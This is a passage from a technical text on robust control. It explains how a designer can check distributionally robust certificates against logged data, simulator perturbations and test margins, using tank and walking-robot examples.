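Certified costs can be far above measured ones. In Herceg's smallest experiment, the certified cost was 30 times the measured one. A more basic weakness is that training data cannot justify the radius. Tests need no radius, but they cover only the conditions someone thought to try and can easily miss a rare one. They can also stop too soon, as with the residual controllers that became unstable only after the training horizon. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a designer can use each to check the other.

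A designer can use logged data to detect a shift that is too large for the guarantee. With a model, the designer can recover the disturbances from the model's prediction errors, as the Youla design does, although those errors also include any model error. Comparing whole trajectories rarely works with a moderate amount of data. Suppose the tank's inflows over 100 steps are independent with standard deviation 0.5, and the wet season adds 0.1 to each. The true shift is 1, but a dry-season trajectory is typically 7.07 from another dry-season trajectory and 7.14 from a wet-season one.

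Testing a single well-chosen direction is much more informative. The sum of the 100 inflows, divided by 10, is the component of w along a unit vector. It rises by 1 in the wet season, and with 50 logged runs from each season the standard error of the difference is only 0.1. The W₁ distance along any one direction is never larger than the full distance, so the certificate no longer applies if the distance along one direction is clearly above ρ. A small distance along one direction does not prove that the full shift is small, so the designer should check several directions, including the one that the closed loop amplifies most.

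Attacks within the certified radius test L, the other number in the bound. In a simulator, the designer can repeat a run with slightly different disturbances and divide the change in cost by the distance between the two trajectories. A ratio above L proves the certificate is wrong, perhaps because of a programming error or because the simulator behaves differently from the model used to derive L. Otherwise, the largest ratio gives the lower bound described earlier. If it is close to L, a better proof could lower the certificate only slightly, and to reduce it further the designer must change the policy or justify a smaller radius.

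A designer can extend a test result to shifted distributions by recording how close each run came to failure. Suppose the tank completes 100 runs under D and the water always stays at least 1 below the rim. Then, at 95% confidence, the probability of a smaller margin is below 3%. The highest water level has Lipschitz constant 1.15, so by the earlier bound, a W₁ shift of ρ adds at most 1.15ρ to this figure. At ρ = 0.02, the probability of overflow is at most 5.3%. If the designer can instead limit the W₂ distance to 0.2, the added term is (1.15 × 0.2)² and the bound is 8.3%. The designer must fix the required margin before the test, because choosing it afterwards would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

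Hardware runs are scarce, so it makes sense to use many of them to test delays, payloads, camera positions and other changes that the certificate does not cover. These runs can also show where the certificate's assumptions stop holding. The walking robot carried 7.5 kg but fell at 8 kg, so a designer who includes its payload in w should limit the ambiguity set to masses safely below 7.5 kg and repeat the test near that limit.
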